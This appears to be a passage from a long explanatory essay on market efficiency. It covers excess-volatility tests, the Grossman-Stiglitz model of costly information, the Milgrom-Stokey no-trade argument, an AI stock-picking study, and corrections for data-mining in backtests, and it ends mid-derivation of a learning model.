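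Changes in the required return cannot explain every forecast, however. A rise from 4 to 8 percent a year adds only about 0.016 percentage points to the return per trading day. Sims (1980), in *Martingale-Like Behavior of Prices*, proved that even with risk-averse investors, price changes in a competitive market without trading costs become almost entirely unpredictable as the interval gets shorter. Tests on daily data therefore provide evidence about how well a market works. Sims warned against using them to conclude that prices are unpredictable over years.

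### Beatable markets and correct prices

People often use "efficient" for two different claims, which the economist Richard Thaler separates. The first, "no free lunch", is that nobody can reliably beat the market without taking more risk. The second, "the price is right", is that a share's price equals the value of its expected future payments. If prices are right, public information offers no free lunch, but prices can be wrong without anyone being able to profit from it.

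Suppose the shares in a market index are worth 100 dollars but trade at 120, and that on average 2 percent of the gap closes each month. The expected loss from the overpricing is 40 cents, or 0.33 percent of the price, in the first month. If monthly returns have a standard deviation of 5 percent, a statistician would need about 75 years of monthly returns to detect an average loss of that size at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A trader who bet against the index could also run out of money if the price rose to 150 first.

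Robert Shiller and Lawrence Summers proposed models of this kind in the 1980s, and Fama agrees that tests on short-term returns would miss such errors. The errors should produce visible reversals over several years, since a price that is too high must eventually come down. Fama reports that an early study he wrote with Kenneth French seemed to find these reversals in three- to five-year returns, but that the evidence disappeared when they left out 1926 to 1940.

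Prices stay close to value only if investors respond when prices drift away from it. *Price Agnostic Demand* (2026) gives the example of an investor who expects the S&P 500 to be at 4,200 in a year. At a price of 4,000, the expected return is 5 percent. At 3,000, with the same information, it would be 40 percent, and in standard models the investor would rush to buy. An investor who takes the current price as a fair starting point and expects 5 percent from any price would have no such reason to buy more. If most investors behaved like this, a wrong price could last a long time.

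### Do prices move too much?

In 1981 Shiller published a test of whether prices are right that does not depend on anyone's trading profits. Let $p^*_t$ be the discounted value of the dividends that companies actually go on to pay. Nobody knows it at time $t$, but if the required return is constant, the price should be the best forecast of it. The forecast error $e_t$ must then be uncorrelated with the price, since otherwise investors could use the price to improve the forecast. Because $p^*_t = p_t + e_t$,

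$$\operatorname{Var}(p^*_t) = \operatorname{Var}(p_t) + \operatorname{Var}(e_t) \ge \operatorname{Var}(p_t)$$

Prices should therefore vary less than the value they forecast. In the earlier example, wheat will be worth 4 or 6 dollars, a variance of 1. After the crop report, its futures price is 4.40 or 5.60 dollars, a variance of 0.36, and the remaining 0.64 is the variance of the forecast error. A futures price that swung between 3 and 7 dollars could not be a sensible forecast, because it would vary more than the value of the wheat.

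Shiller found that stock prices varied far more than this limit allows. LeRoy and Richard Porter had circulated a similar result in 1975. According to LeRoy, the most dramatic case was 19 October 1987, when US shares lost about 22 percent of their value without any economic news of comparable importance.

*Excess Volatility in Finance*, a set of lecture notes, gives a modern comparison in which changes in the stock index had a standard deviation of 14.8 percent, against only 0.7 percent for an index based on what companies later earned. This gap is weaker evidence against market efficiency than it looks, because even a perfectly rational price jumps when news arrives, while an index calculated from later earnings already includes that news and so moves smoothly by construction. The inequality above limits the variance of prices, not of their changes. Changes in a third index, based on the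 earnings that analysts expected at the time, had a standard deviation of 14.6 percent. Changing expectations could therefore account for most of the movement in prices, but the expectations themselves may have been too volatile.

Defenders of efficiency replied that the early tests were statistically biased. LeRoy accepts that several biases favoured finding excess volatility, but reports that later tests without them still found it, though perhaps by a smaller margin. The more important reply is that the required return is not constant. In the recession example, the price falls by 3.7 percent although the expected payout stays the same, and this fall would be counted as excess volatility in a test like Shiller's. Fama therefore thinks the tests are useful for showing that expected returns vary, but not for deciding whether they vary for good reasons.

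That reply works only if investors dislike risk enough to move prices so much. Economists can measure this dislike by asking what chance of success a person would need to accept a gamble that either doubles or halves their wealth. LeRoy (2013), in *Can Risk Aversion Explain Stock Price Volatility?*, considers a chance of about 67 percent reasonable, which corresponds to a risk aversion of 2. He and Kevin Lansing calculated that their model needs a risk aversion of around 4 or 5 to match actual volatility. At 5, a person would refuse the gamble unless the chance of success were at least 94 percent. This calculation assumes that investors can foresee all future dividends. With less foresight, they would have to be even more risk-averse. This is a serious problem for simple models of rational pricing, though a model with different preferences might do better.

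Stock prices can be too volatile and still contain a great deal of information. In *The Impressive Markets Hypothesis*, Ezratty, Garvey and colleagues (2026) tested whether prices forecast how companies will perform, using more than 3,000 US shares a year from 2004 to 2024. They compared each company's price with the accounting value of its assets minus its debts, then looked at the cash its business generated the following year. According to a summary by Alpha Architect (2026), a valuation one standard deviation higher predicted cash flow of nearly 14 percent of assets, up from about 10 percent, after allowing for current profitability.

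Ezratty and three colleagues at the asset manager BlackRock were responding to Cliff Asness of the investment firm AQR, who argued in 2024 that markets had become less efficient, partly because the valuation gap between cheap and expensive shares had grown so wide. They found no sign that prices predicted cash flow any worse when the gap was wide. Over time, prices became better at predicting revenue but worse at predicting profit margins. This may be because the new data investors buy, such as records of card payments and web traffic, mostly cover sales rather than costs.

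The study is good evidence that prices respond to companies' prospects, but it doesn't establish that they respond by the right amount. Suppose one company's prospects justify a price 20 percent above its rival's, and investors pay 60 percent more. The higher price still correctly indicates which company will generate more cash, but the buyers will earn less than they expected. If forecasts of margins have worsened, investors who study costs may have an opportunity, or margins may simply have become harder to predict.

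### Can any evidence count against efficiency?

A defender of efficiency can explain away almost any profitable strategy by arguing that the profit was a reward for risk, would not have covered the strategy's costs, or required a method that nobody had at the time. Critics conclude that no evidence could refute the hypothesis. Merton (1985), in *On the Current State of the Stock Market Rationality Hypothesis*, disagreed and wrote that the theory is "not, however, a tautology". He named two findings that would contradict it: that prices depend in an important way on something other than future cash flows and discount rates, or that investors can systematically identify large differences between price and value.

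Evidence has already refuted some versions of the efficient-market hypothesis. Fama accepts that returns are predictable enough to reject the combination of efficiency and a constant required return, which most economists had used in the 1960s. Jensen wrote in 1978 that no proposition in economics had more solid evidence behind it than market efficiency in general. But according to *The Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2000), a survey from Australia's central bank, two decades of research and market experience had made the hypothesis much more controversial by the end of the century.

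The appeal to risk also has limits. Under $p = E[mx]$, two assets with identical payouts must have the same price whatever $m$ is. If they don't, and traders could cheaply buy one and sell the other, no theory of risk can explain the difference. A weaker limit applies to any strategy. Let $R^e$ be its excess return. Since $E[mR^e] = 0$ and a correlation cannot exceed 1 in size,

$$\frac{E[R^e]}{\sigma(R^e)} \le \frac{\sigma(m)}{E[m]}$$

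where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The left side is the Sharpe ratio. Lars Hansen and Ravi Jagannathan published this bound in 1991. In the example of normal times both sides are 0.2. If a strategy based on public data had a Sharpe ratio of 2 after costs, $m$ would have to vary by at least twice its average. Investors might, for instance, consider a dollar worthless in four years out of five and worth five dollars in the fifth. Few people would accept this as a description of ordinary investors, so the strategy would be strong evidence of mispricing.

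Some tests also don't assume that investors start with correct beliefs. *Martingale Restrictions on Equilibrium Prices of Arrow-Debreu Securities Under Rational Expectations* (1996) describes one for contracts that pay a fixed sum if a certain event happens. For example, a contract that pays 1 dollar after a good harvest might cost 50 cents before a crop report that will move its price to 80 or 20 cents. Among such contracts that eventually pay, the price rises in 80 percent of cases, so the price change divided by the new price averages 0.8 × (0.30/0.80) − 0.2 × (0.30/0.20) = 0. If investors require no reward for risk, this average is zero as long as they interpret the report correctly, even if they were too optimistic about the harvest at the start. An average reliably different from zero would then show that they misinterpret the report.

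Evidence against efficiency may be hard to find because those who have it keep it secret. Merton noted that researchers could sell a profitable pattern to money managers and publish only when they found nothing, so published tests would tend to favour efficiency. Economists therefore turned to the records of professional investors, who would presumably use any secret models. Jensen studied 115 funds from 1945 to 1964 and found that on average they earned 1.1 percent a year less than expected for their risk, or 0.4 percent less before expenses. Merton cautioned that fund returns vary too much for such studies to rule out managers skilled enough to earn their fees, which were between 0.25 and 1 percent a year.

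A convincing test against efficiency would require the forecaster to specify the method, the trading costs and the model of risk before seeing any results. The data would have to be public, and other traders would have to know the method already. If the strategy then earned a high Sharpe ratio after costs for many years, a defender of efficiency could no longer say that the method was unavailable, and could explain the profit as a reward for risk only by assuming that investors had very implausible preferences.

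## Why some predictability has to remain

Competition among traders cannot remove every predictable price change. Traders remove these changes because the work is profitable. If they removed all of them, the work would earn nothing, traders would stop doing it, and the predictable changes would return. Grossman and Stiglitz modeled this paradox in 1980 in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. In their model, a market can reach only an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices are wrong by just enough to pay the people who correct them.

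### A market in which information costs money

The model has a safe asset and one share, which will pay

$$u = \theta + \varepsilon$$

Research can discover $\theta$, but nobody can foresee $\varepsilon$. Any trader can learn $\theta$ by paying a cost $c$. The traders are otherwise alike, with the same risk aversion $a$. If the safe asset pays no interest and the share costs $P$, a trader who has bought the information wants to hold

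$$X_I = \frac{\theta - P}{a\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

shares. The holding rises with the expected profit and falls with the risk that remains.

Traders who save the fee see only the price. They know that informed traders push it up when $\theta$ is high, so they treat a high price as good news about the share. If $\theta$ were the only thing that moved the price, they could work out its exact value for free. But the supply of shares also varies at random, perhaps because some owners need cash. A low price may then mean bad news or just many sellers. Grossman and Stiglitz show that reading the price is equivalent to observing

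$$w = \theta - \frac{a\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\lambda}(x - \bar{x})$$

where $x$ is the supply per trader, $\bar{x}$ its average and $\lambda$ the share of traders who are informed. The second term is noise, and it shrinks as $\lambda$ grows.

As more traders buy the information, it becomes less valuable, because the price reveals more of it and fewer uninformed traders remain to trade against. Traders stop switching when the informed and the uninformed are equally well off, which happens when

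$$e^{ac}\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u \mid \theta)}{\operatorname{Var}(u \mid P)}} = 1$$

The first factor is the burden of the fee. The square root compares the uncertainty of someone who knows $\theta$ with that of someone who knows only the price. Rearranging gives the R² of the informed trader's forecast, with the best forecast from the price as the benchmark:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u \mid \theta)}{\operatorname{Var}(u \mid P)} = 1 - e^{-2ac}$$

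This much predictability has to remain, or nobody would pay for the information. In the table, $\theta$ and $\varepsilon$ each have a standard deviation of 1 dollar, risk aversion is 1, and the supply per trader has a standard deviation of 0.1 shares.

| Cost of the information | Traders who buy it | R² that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 19% | 18% |
| 5 cents | 29% | 9.5% |
| 1 cent | 70% | 2.0% |
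| 0.5 cents | 99% | 1.0% |

The inputs are invented, so only the direction matters. Cheaper information attracts more traders and leaves less to predict.

The amount of noise doesn't affect the last column. If supply varied twice as much, that alone would make the price reveal less, but at a cost of 5 cents the share of traders who buy the information would also double, to 58 percent, exactly canceling the effect. With no noise, the model has no equilibrium. If anyone paid for the information, the price would reveal it, so each buyer could save the fee and do just as well. If nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing, and the first person to pay would profit.

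### Why anyone trades with the better informed

Informed traders can recover their costs only if somebody trades with them and loses. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, asked why anyone would. Suppose traders have already made all the trades they wanted for reasons other than betting, such as insurance, and one of them then receives a private report on the grain crop. Any new offer to trade can only be an attempt to win a bet at the other side's expense, so whoever receives it has reason to be wary.

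Their example works as a bet on the harvest. Ann wins a dollar from Bob if the harvest is good and pays him a dollar if it is bad. The crop is in one of five conditions, with these probabilities:

| Condition | Good harvest | Bad harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Ann can tell only whether the condition is in the group {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}. Bob can tell only whether it is in {1}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}. Suppose the true condition is 3. Ann knows that it is 3 or 4, which makes a good harvest twice as likely as a bad one. Bob knows that it is 2 or 3, which makes a bad harvest twice as likely as a good one. Both like the bet and will make it if they think no further.

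Now suppose each considers what the other's acceptance would mean. In condition 1, Bob would refuse because he would know that a good harvest was likely. So if Ann saw {1, 2} and Bob accepted, the condition would have to be 2, where a bad harvest is three times as likely as a good one. Ann should therefore refuse whenever she sees {1, 2}. By the same reasoning, Bob should refuse whenever he sees {4, 5}. Ann, who has actually seen {3, 4}, realises that Bob will accept only in condition 3. The chances there are even, so anyone even slightly averse to risk would decline.

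Milgrom and Stokey proved that private information alone cannot lead risk-averse people to trade if they have no other motive, agree on how to interpret evidence, and all know that the others are equally rational. Prices can still change, because everyone revises the price at which they would be content to keep what they have. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that the theorem assumes every trader can calculate the equilibrium price, and so leaves out how prices form.

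People trade shares in huge volumes, so some of these assumptions must fail. *Noise Traders* (Dow and Gorton, 2006) reviews the usual explanation, which is that some people trade for reasons unrelated to information and lose money on average. They might be people who need cash after losing a job, people following a fad, or fund managers trading to look well informed. Dow and Gorton consider it an open question who these traders are and how they survive their losses.

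More recent models require less noise or none. *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (2026) shows that information keeps its value without noise traders if investors become more willing to take a given risk as they grow richer. In *Equilibrium Information Aggregation under Machine Learning* (Ellis, Piccione and Zhang, 2026), traders learn with a Chow-Liu tree, a simple algorithm that keeps only the strongest links between variables. If the price were a nearly perfect guide to value, each trader's algorithm would use only the price and ignore the trader's private signals. Demand would then not respond to changes in supply, and the market could not clear. The price must therefore fall short of full information by some margin, even when supply hardly varies. This result depends on the algorithm being simple, since traders who made full use of the probabilities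 would bring the price much closer to value.

Kadan and Manela (2026), in *The Value of Information*, estimated how much informed traders earn from everyone else. An uninformed trader loses whenever the price rises as they buy or falls as they sell. For US shares from September 2003 to December 2024, these losses come to about $13,700 per stock per day, or 0.04 percent of the market's value a year. Over roughly the same period, investors paid active managers 0.50 percent a year. Kadan and Manela call this a puzzle, because the fees are more than ten times what the managers could have earned from information. Part of the gap may come from the method, which assumes that dealers compete and set prices correctly given the orders they see. An error that dealers shared with everyone else might not show up in the estimate.

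### The cost of public data

The information in the Grossman-Stiglitz model doesn't have to be secret. The result is the same if $\theta$ is what a trader could learn by analysing published accounts and $c$ is the cost of the analysis. Someone must find the accounts, match them to companies that have merged or changed their names, correct errors, understand the footnotes, and pay for the computers and staff that turn all this into a forecast.

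Even getting the documents used to take effort. US company filings became free and immediately available online only in the 1990s, with the regulator's EDGAR system. *More is Less*, a study of how publishing such information affects markets, uses EDGAR's introduction as a natural experiment. EDGAR made filings free and easy to get, but readers still have to analyse them.

Analyzing public data can be harder than obtaining it. Weinberger (2026), in *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, argues that a market is efficient only relative to a trader's computing power, because a stronger processor can find patterns in data that a weaker one can't distinguish from randomness. For example, the output of a computer's random-number generator passes statistical tests for randomness, yet anyone who knows the formula and the starting value can predict every number.

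People who can't do this analysis themselves can get some of it from prices. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) compared a simple and a more capable model that forecast US companies' earnings from public data. Across 58,807 company-quarters, adding current market data such as the share price cut the simple model's squared error by 0.60 percent and the capable model's by 0.14 percent. In Shimao's simulated markets, the benefit of upgrading to a stronger neural network fell by 44 percent as more traders upgraded. The remaining 56 percent had to cover the cost of upgrading, as $c$ must be covered in the older model.

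### The AI analyst

In 2025 Ed deHaan, Chanseok Lee, Miao Liu and Suzie Noh tried to measure what it costs investors to use public data fully. They built an "AI analyst" to improve the portfolios of US mutual funds (Walsh 2025, *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*). The analyst was a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees. Each tree sorts companies by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether their trading volume is above a certain level.

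The forest used 170 public variables, from Treasury rates and credit ratings to the tone of companies' earnings calls. The researchers trained it on data from 1980 onwards and, according to CXO Advisory's *"Hire" an AI Analyst?* (2025), retrained it each year on all the data up to that point. They applied it to 3,337 actively managed funds from 1990 to 2020. Each quarter it sorted stocks into ten groups by expected performance. It swapped a fund's weaker holdings for similar stocks with better prospects, and moved the money from very poor ones into an index fund. The number of stocks and the level of risk had to stay close to the original. At the end of the quarter the researchers reset the portfolio to the manager's actual holdings and repeated the process.

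The managers had earned an average alpha of 2.8 million dollars per fund per quarter. The AI analyst's changes added 17.1 million, about six times as much, and it beat 93 percent of the managers over the lives of their funds. It relied mostly on complicated combinations of simple variables such as company size and trading volume. It did equally well when it chose whole portfolios itself. McKenna's *This Stanford professor built a 'Terminator' AI fund manager* reports that this version put an average of 42 percent of the money into index funds, and that most of the improved portfolios gained by becoming less risky. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from dropping managers' poor choices, which is easier than finding exceptional stocks.

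The researchers interpret the $17.1 million as a lower bound on the cost of processing public information. A sensible manager would keep hiring analysts as long as they brought in more than they cost. If managers passed up $17.1 million a quarter, the extra analysis must have cost at least that much. The average fund charged its investors only $3.6 million a quarter in fees, which could not have covered that cost.

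The main problem with this interpretation is that nobody had the method for much of the period. Leo Breiman published the random forest in its standard form in 2001, eleven years after the test begins. Under Timmermann and Granger's definition, the early profits are therefore consistent with an efficient market. The researchers reply that a firm could have done the same work before AI by hiring enough quantitative analysts. This is convincing for the data, which a large staff could have compiled by hand, but less so for the method. A manager in 1992 with a hundred new analysts would not have known to ask them for a random forest. If getting the gain required inventing a new method, the cost was indeed high, but the figure then measures technical progress more than the cost of reading accounts. Results for 2001 to 2020 alone would be better evidence.

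Managers may also have had little reason to pay for the work. A manager who charges 1 percent of assets collects only 171,000 dollars a year on an extra 17.1 million, unless the better results attract new investors. The manager might therefore skip an analysis even if it would earn the fund much more than it cost.

The gain was also available to only one fund at a time. If a thousand funds had each earned another 17.1 million dollars a quarter, other investors would have had to lose about 68 billion dollars a year. In a market worth 50 trillion dollars, the total profit from information would be 20 billion by Kadan and Manela's estimate. Noh told Walsh that much of the advantage would disappear if every investor used the tool.

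### When the money runs out

A trader who has paid for good information may still be unable to use it. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1997 that the people who correct prices mostly manage money for clients, who judge them by recent results. Dow and Gorton include this constraint among the "limits to arbitrage" that let noise traders survive.

Suppose a fund knows that a share trading at 80 dollars is worth 100. It has 10 million dollars from clients, borrows another 10 million and buys 250,000 shares. The price then falls to 60. The shares are now worth 15 million and the fund still owes 10 million, so its clients have lost half their money. If they withdraw 2 million, and the lender insists that the fund borrow no more than its clients still have in it, the fund must sell 9 million dollars' worth of shares, even though the expected gain has risen from 25 to 67 percent. Its selling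 pushes the price further below the share's value.

The remaining predictability can therefore be greatest when prices are most wrong, and an investor who doesn't have to answer to clients or lenders is best placed to profit from it.

### What the average active investor earns

In 1991 William Sharpe, after whom the Sharpe ratio is named, published a short argument about who can beat the market. Let $w$ be the share of the market that index investors hold. They own every stock in proportion to its value, so they earn the market return $R_M$. All other investors count as active and earn $R_A$ on average. Together the two groups own the whole market, and hence

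$$wR_M + (1-w)R_A = R_M \quad\Rightarrow\quad R_A = R_M$$

If the market returns 8 percent, the average actively managed dollar also earns 8 percent before costs. If active management costs 0.7 percent and an index fund costs 0.05 percent, active investors keep 7.3 percent on average and index investors keep 7.95 percent. This is true whether or not prices are right. Skilled active investors can still beat the market, but other active investors must then trail it by the same total amount before costs.

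Lasse Heje Pedersen pointed out in 2018 that the arithmetic assumes index investors never have to trade. They do, because companies issue new shares and buy back old ones, and indexes add and drop companies. Suppose index funds hold 40 billion dollars of a 100 billion dollar market and active investors hold the other 60 billion. Active investors buy all the shares of a new company for 1 billion. A week later the company is worth 1.1 billion, and the index funds buy their 40 percent. The active investors have made 100 million dollars, about 0.17 percent of their holdings, that the index funds missed. Active investors as a group can therefore beat index funds before costs, and index funds pay some of the cost of making prices accurate. In this example the gain is well below the 0.7 percent that active management costs.

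Sharpe's arithmetic covers all active investors, including households, so professional funds could in principle win at the expense of amateurs, but most do not. SPIVA, a regular report by S&P Dow Jones Indices, found that 67 percent of active funds investing in large US companies trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026. The figure was 65 percent in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *Active managers stumble again in 2025 as large caps dominate* (2026). A fund can trail because it holds less of the few giant companies that lead the index, but in the first half of 2026 small and medium-sized companies did better than large ones.

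Fees explain only part of the shortfall. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025* reports that 67 percent of institutional accounts in large US companies trailed the index in 2025 even before fees. Some types of fund do worse over longer periods. InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* reports that only 5 percent of active funds in large growth companies survived for ten years and beat comparable index funds, compared with 25.5 percent of those in large value companies, whose shares look cheap relative to the figures in their financial accounts.

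These figures are consistent with some managers forecasting well, but they show that an investor can't count on finding one by picking a fund at random. In *Efficiently Inefficient Markets for Assets and Asset Management*, Gârleanu and Pedersen (2018) apply the logic of Grossman and Stiglitz to choosing a manager. Finding a good manager also takes research, so investors who do it should on average earn enough extra to cover its cost.

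The best-known exception is the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, a firm founded by the mathematician James Simons. According to Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Medallion returned an average of about 66 percent a year before fees and about 39 percent after fees from 1988 to 2018. Luck or a reward for ordinary market risk could hardly explain such a record. Much of the fund's data consisted of prices that others could also have bought, but Renaissance began collecting and cleaning them earlier and more thoroughly than its competitors, and employed mathematicians and physicists to search them for patterns. The firm has kept its methods secret, and Medallion no longer accepts money from the public. Renaissance also pays out the fund's profits and limits its size, because larger trades would move prices against it.

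## Patterns that are visible only in hindsight

Renaissance searched price records for patterns, and anyone with a computer can now do the same. But past data always contain patterns that nobody could have used at the time. Some appear because researchers try many trading rules and a few work by luck. Others appear without any search, because past investors were still learning what companies were worth, and their errors look obvious to someone with the later data.

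### The best of a thousand useless rules

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 unrelated trading rules, such as buying after three falls in a row or selling at every full moon, on ten years of returns that are pure noise. The true average profit of each rule is zero. The researcher computes a t-statistic for each rule, which is its average profit divided by the typical error in that average. Each t-statistic is close to a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it falls above 1.96 or below -1.96 5 percent of the time. About 25 of the rules will therefore appear to make money and another 25 to lose it.

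The best rule will look much better than that. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, gave an approximation for the largest of $K$ independent draws:

$$E[\max] \approx (1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right) + \gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ke}\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, $\gamma$ is about 0.577 and $e$ is about 2.718. For 1,000 rules the formula gives 0.423 × 3.09 + 0.577 × 3.37, or about 3.25. A useless rule tested alone would do this well about once in 1,700 tries. Over ten years, a t-statistic of 3.25 corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 3.25/√10, or about 1.

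Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, simulated such searches 1,000 times, then tested each winning rule on later data. The simulations ignore the sign of the t-statistic, because a researcher can reverse a rule that loses money, so the best result is slightly larger than in the formula.

| Rules tried | Best t-statistic in the search | Same rule on later data | Searches whose best rule passes 1.96 |
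|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 5% |
| 10 | 1.90 | 0.81 | 40% |
| 100 | 2.79 | 0.82 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.48 | 0.80 | 100% |

On later data the winner does no better than any other useless rule, whose t-statistic averages about 0.80 when the sign is ignored.

Searching among similar rules is less misleading. When Nikolopoulos put 500 rules into ten groups of near-duplicates, the best averaged 1.90, the same as for ten unrelated rules. But tuning a single model can still mislead, even though its versions make similar forecasts. In another simulation, 400 versions of a boosting model (which adds up many small decision trees) were so highly correlated that they counted as only three unrelated rules, yet the best averaged 2.56, about what a search of 50 unrelated rules would produce. Nikolopoulos attributes this to the model's flexibility, which lets it fit chance patterns in a sample even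 when its versions resemble one another.

### Correcting for the search

The simplest remedy is to require a higher t-statistic. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5 percent significance level by the number of tests. With 1,000 rules, each must pass at the 0.005 percent level, which requires a t-statistic of 4.06. The chance that even one useless rule passes is then at most 5 percent.

Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2014), in *…and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, applied the Bonferroni correction and two milder ones to 316 factors, variables that researchers had proposed to explain why some stocks earn more than others. Holm's method starts with the strongest result and lowers the threshold a little after each one that passes. The Benjamini-Hochberg-Yekutieli (BHY) method limits the expected share of false results among those that pass, instead of the chance of any false result. In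 an example with ten factors whose t-statistics run from 1.99 to 5.34, all ten pass the usual threshold, but only three pass under Bonferroni, four under Holm and six under BHY.

For factors proposed by 2012, the three t-statistic thresholds were 3.78, 3.64 and 3.39. These figures leave out failed tests that nobody published. Harvey and colleagues estimated that their list was missing 71 percent of the factors anyone had tried, and they recommended a t-statistic of at least 3.18 for a new factor. They concluded that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false.

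Some economists disagree and argue that most of the published predictors are real. Luck alone produces a t-statistic beyond 3 in only about one test in 370, so a hundred such results would require about 37,000 tests, unless researchers also adjusted their data and methods until each result looked good. A higher threshold also rejects more real patterns. A pattern just strong enough to give a t-statistic of 2 on average passes a threshold of 1.96 about half the time, but passes 3.18 only 12 percent of the time.

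Investors usually judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which they can correct in the same way. Campbell Harvey and Yan Liu, in *Backtesting*, convert the Sharpe ratio into a t-statistic, correct it for the number of tests and convert it back. In their example a t-statistic of 3.0 becomes 2.0, which cuts the Sharpe ratio by a third. Under Bonferroni's method, a correction this large takes about 18 tests.

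The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, introduced, also allows for returns that are not normally distributed. It compares the strategy's Sharpe ratio $SR$ with $SR_0$, the best that luck would be expected to produce in a search of the same size:

$$DSR = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(SR - SR_0)\sqrt{n-1}}{\sqrt{1 - \text{skew}\cdot SR + \frac{\text{kurt}-1}{4}\,SR^2}}\right)$$

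Here $n$ is the number of returns, and both Sharpe ratios are for a single period, such as a month. Skewness and kurtosis describe the shape of the return distribution, and including them lowers the score of a strategy that usually makes small gains but occasionally crashes.

Suppose the best of 1,000 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.2 over 120 months, with normally distributed returns. Its monthly ratio is 0.346, while the best of 1,000 useless strategies would reach about 0.297 ($SR_0$), so its deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.70. If the researcher had tested only this strategy, $SR_0$ would be zero and the deflated Sharpe ratio would be above 0.999.

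Software such as fynance's *deflated_sharpe_ratio* does the calculation, but the user must enter the number of strategies tried. Nikolopoulos points out that in machine learning this number is often unknown or practically infinite. A researcher who tests one idea from a published article may be relying on a search that other people did.

A researcher who holds back data until the end does not need to count how many rules were tried. The researcher chooses a rule using the earlier years, then tests it once on the rest. A useless rule has about a 5 percent chance of passing, however large the search was. But this protection lasts for only one test, because reusing the held-back data makes them part of the search. If the researcher tries another useless rule on the same data after each failure, the chance that one has passed by the twentieth attempt is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent, assuming the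 tests are independent.

Harvey and colleagues add that past data are never truly new, because researchers can already see them. Someone designing a strategy today knows which industries did well in the test years, even without opening the data file, and a language model may have memorized far more. Only future returns avoid this problem, and they take years to collect.

### Testing a method where nothing is predictable

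Nikolopoulos proposes running a researcher's whole procedure, from preparing the data to placing the trades, on artificial markets before trusting it on real ones. Four of the five markets have no predictable returns. Of those four, one is pure noise, two have volatility that clusters, and one has a common source of risk that a careless researcher might mistake for skill.

In the fifth market, recorded prices bounce between the price at which traders can buy and the lower price at which they can sell. Recorded returns therefore tend to reverse, but a trader who bet on the reversals would buy at the higher price and sell at the lower one. The table shows how often each of four procedures produced a t-statistic beyond 1.96, as a share of simulations.

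| Procedure | Noise, search period | Noise, later data | Price bounce, later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades at random | 6% | 5% | 7% |
| Picks the best of 100 useless rules | 99% | 6% | 6% |
| Bets that returns reverse | 6% | 4% | 100% |
| Uses tomorrow's return by mistake | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Testing on later data catches the lucky rule, but not a programming error that lets a procedure use tomorrow's return. Testing on the artificial markets catches this error because the procedure appears to predict returns that are pure noise. It also catches the flaw in the reversal strategy, which would pass an ordinary out-of-sample test if its backtest assumed that it could trade at recorded prices.

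Passing the audit does not prove that a forecast is real. Researchers could tune a procedure until it passes, so Nikolopoulos suggests that an auditor keep some of the artificial markets secret.

Failing to find a pattern on later data is also weak evidence that none exists. In ten-year simulations where 10 percent of any daily move of more than one standard deviation carried over to the next day, the test detected the pattern 64 percent of the time. When 25 percent carried over, but only after moves of more than three standard deviations, it detected the pattern 6.5 percent of the time, barely more often than expected by chance.

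The paper's three case studies only partly support its abstract, which says they confirm that many apparent findings are artifacts. A deep-learning model that traded an S&P 500 fund had an alpha of 0.39 percent a year after 2015, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A simpler model that chose among 25 stock portfolios had a t-statistic of 3.15 from 1991 to 2025, or 2.71 after allowing for three common risk exposures. Both are above the usual threshold of 1.96 but below the 3.18 that Harvey and colleagues recommend. In the third study, tuning volatility forecasts on data out of time order caused almost no error. The simulations are much stronger evidence, because Nikolopoulos knew in advance what was predictable in them.

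### Errors that nobody could have foreseen

An analyst who tests a single hypothesis can still find a pattern that was useless at the time. Martin and Nagel (2022), in *Market efficiency in the age of big data*, model a market of $N$ companies with $J$ known characteristics, such as size, debt or the wording of annual reports. A period in the model lasts about a decade. The growth of the companies' dividends over a period is

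$$\Delta y_t = Xg + e_t$$

The table $X$ lists each company's characteristics, $g$ contains the $J$ coefficients that link them to growth, and $e_t$ is luck, with a variance of 1. Investors know $X$ but not $g$. They do know that the coefficients are probably small, because each comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\theta/J$. After $t$ periods their best estimate is

$$\tilde g_t = \left[\frac{J}{\theta t}I + X'X\right]^{-1}X'\,\overline{\Delta y}_t$$

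where $\overline{\Delta y}_t$ is average growth so far and $I$ is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression, a standard machine-learning method that shrinks estimates towards zero. Investors need it because an ordinary regression with as many characteristics as companies would fit past growth perfectly, luck included, and forecast badly.

Investors in the model don't mind risk, and the interest rate is zero. The price is therefore the expected dividend, $p_t = y_t + X\tilde g_t$, and no risk premium can explain a predictable return. The return, in dollars, is simply the investors' forecast error:

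$$r_{t+1} = y_{t+1} - p_t = X(g - \tilde g_t) + e_{t+1}$$

Martin and Nagel split this error into three parts:

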